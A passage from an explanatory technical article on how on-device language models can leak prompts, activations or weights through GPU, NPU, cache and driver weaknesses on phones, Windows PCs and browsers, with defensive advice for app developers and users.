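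Published work suggests that protected virtual machines still can't use the accelerator on phones that people can buy. Moon and colleagues had to extend the hypervisor before a protected virtual machine could safely use the NPU, and they did so on a development board. An app developer can't make this change, so the phone maker would have to include it in the phone's software, along with a safe way to hand over the accelerator and clear it.

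### Windows

Since Windows 10, Windows has given each process its own GPU address space on graphics cards whose drivers support it. One program's GPU kernel therefore can't reach another program's GPU memory through an ordinary address. Microsoft doesn't appear to consider data left inside the compute units covered by this protection, since it told CERT/CC that the LeftoverLocals behaviour was by design.

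Ordinary Windows programs also have fewer restrictions than phone apps. They can use the GPU while minimised and can usually open the user's files, so a spy program could try both the model-file attack and a GPU attack on the same laptop.

For stronger protection, a Windows program can put some of its code and data in a virtualization-based enclave. The Windows hypervisor isolates this memory from the rest of the program and from the operating system, so even an administrator can't normally read it. An enclave suits passwords and encryption keys. It could also hold a prompt, but its code runs on the CPU and can call only a limited set of system functions. To use the GPU or NPU, the enclave would have to pass the data to the unprotected part of the program. A developer could mask the data first, as Slalom does, but masking creates storage and speed problems for language models.

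Copilot+ PCs are Windows laptops with an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second. Recall, a feature on these machines, saves searchable screenshots of the user's activity. Microsoft uses enclaves to protect the screenshots and the keys that decrypt them. Neither this use of enclaves nor the Copilot+ label means that a chat model on the NPU runs in protected memory.

### Models and spies in a browser

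Some people run language models inside a web page. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite private text processing in the browser as one use of on-device models. Such pages use the GPU through WebGPU, whose designers have to assume that any page could be malicious.

WebGPU sets a kernel's local memory to zero before the kernel can read it, so a page that tries to copy leftover data gets only zeros. The browser also adds code to kernels to keep each memory access within bounds. If a kernel asks for item 5,000 in a list of 4,096 items, this code might return the last item or zero instead of whatever is in memory beyond the list. WebGPU appeared safe in Trail of Bits' tests, which the company attributes to checks of this kind.

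Zeroing should cost a language model very little. Suppose each workgroup uses 16 KB of local memory and a compute unit can write 128 bytes per cycle. Clearing then takes 128 cycles, or 0.064 microseconds at 2 GHz. If the model runs 300 kernels per token and each compute unit handles ten workgroups per kernel, the total is

300 × 10 × 0.064 = 192 microseconds per token.

At 20 tokens per second, each token takes 50,000 microseconds, so the model would slow down by about 0.4%. The slowdown from bounds checks is harder to estimate because they add a little work to many separate memory accesses. It should be smallest during decoding, when the GPU spends much of its time waiting for weights from memory, and larger during prefill, when the GPU does more arithmetic.

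These protections stop a web page from reading what an earlier program left behind, but they don't necessarily erase what the page's own kernels leave in local memory when they finish. If someone runs a chat model in a browser on an unpatched M2 MacBook, a listener installed as an ordinary program might still be able to read the model's leftover activations.

### Does moving the model to an NPU help?

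A model that runs entirely on an NPU leaves nothing in the GPU's registers or local memory. It doesn't compete with a spy's kernels for the GPU's compute units, and the GPU's performance counters reveal less about it.

An NPU is also harder to program than a GPU. The LeftoverLocals listener was a few lines of ordinary GPU code, while an app normally gives an NPU a whole model for the system to compile. ANE Guide's *Security and isolation*, part of an unofficial guide to Apple's NPU, describes a further check that ties each loaded program to the code-signing identity of the app that submitted it, so another app can't attach to the program or its cached data. According to the guide, the operating system's kernel checks where a program came from, and the NPU's firmware then checks only things like memory bounds and data types. The firmware would therefore do little to stop an attacker who got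 past the kernel.

Much of the exposure is outside the NPU, though. The NPU still reads weights from unified memory. If it looks up the embedding rows itself, those reads may pass through a system-level cache that a CPU program can probe, as the GPU's reads did on the M1. If the CPU does the lookup, the CPU cache attacks still apply. The detokenizer also runs on the CPU, and the GPU usually draws the finished reply on the screen.

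An NPU could also have timing leaks. A spy could repeatedly submit a small job and measure how long it waits for the chat model to finish. On iPhones, this might be easier to do in the background than the same attack on the GPU, although the spy would still need one of the exceptions that give a background app CPU time. In the forum thread *Is Core AI capable of submitting Neural Engine requests in the background?*, a developer reported that the Neural Engine accepted background work reliably in iOS 26, but not in the first test version of iOS 27. Apple replied but did not make clear whether the change was deliberate.

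None of the attacks described earlier read another app's data from an NPU, but researchers have studied GPUs much more. Researchers at North Carolina State University placed a probe near a Google Edge TPU, a small add-on accelerator, and used its electromagnetic signals to work out the layer settings of the networks running on it. The attack required physical access to the hardware and revealed the networks' design, but not their weights or the user's data.

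NPU drivers can have the same kinds of memory errors as GPU drivers. In October 2024 Qualcomm patched CVE-2024-43047, a flaw that attackers were already using. It was in the software for the chip's signal processor, which Snapdragon phones also use to run neural networks. Moving a model from the GPU to the NPU does not protect it from an attacker who takes over the phone through such a flaw.

A developer may not be able to guarantee which processor runs the model. In the same forum thread, Apple staff replied that an app can state a preference for the Neural Engine, but that Core AI selects the processor. Apple's *Metal Performance Primitives Programming Guide* (2026) also describes "neural accelerators" in the M5. Despite their name, these are inside the GPU, so a model that uses them may be exposed to GPU attacks.

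An NPU is worth using if the model runs well on it, because it removes the leaks that researchers have demonstrated most clearly on GPUs, but it shouldn't be the only defence.

### What developers can do now

A chat app that runs a public model should protect its token lookups first, because attacks on them work at default settings on many ordinary computers. The app can load a private copy of the model instead of mapping a file that other programs can open. It can also read the whole detokenizer table for every token, which adds very little time. Doing the same for the embedding table takes longer, so it makes most sense for models in which that table is a small share of the weights.

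An app that offers a local server should require a password or key from any program that sends it prompts. This would make it much harder for a spy to learn the patterns that the detokenizer attack depends on, though the spy could still measure the cache. Developers who write their own GPU kernels should also clear local memory at the end of each one.

App developers can leave much of this work to Apple or Google by using the system's own model where it is good enough. They then have to accept whatever the company has done about hardware leaks, which they usually can't inspect.

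A company that wants to keep its weights secret has weaker protection, because third-party apps generally can't run a large model inside a phone's trusted execution environment. If copying the model would seriously harm the business, the safest choice is still to keep it on a server and tell users that their text will leave the device.

### What users can do now

Most users will gain more from installing updates promptly and avoiding untrusted software than from any special setting, because driver flaws are the bigger practical danger. On a laptop, untrusted software can include small utilities and game modifications as well as large programs.

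Among Apple devices, those with an M3, A17 or later chip are better for confidential work. On an iPad that allows background GPU work, it makes sense to stop other apps' exports before starting a sensitive conversation. On AMD graphics hardware, protection also depends on the user turning on the driver's protected mode, if AMD has released one for the chip.

Someone who runs llama.cpp or Ollama on a shared computer can run the server under a separate user account and make the model file unreadable to other users. Turning off simultaneous multithreading slows the computer too much for everyday use. A person with strong reason to fear a targeted attack, such as a journalist protecting a source, would do better to run the model on a separate computer with nothing else installed.
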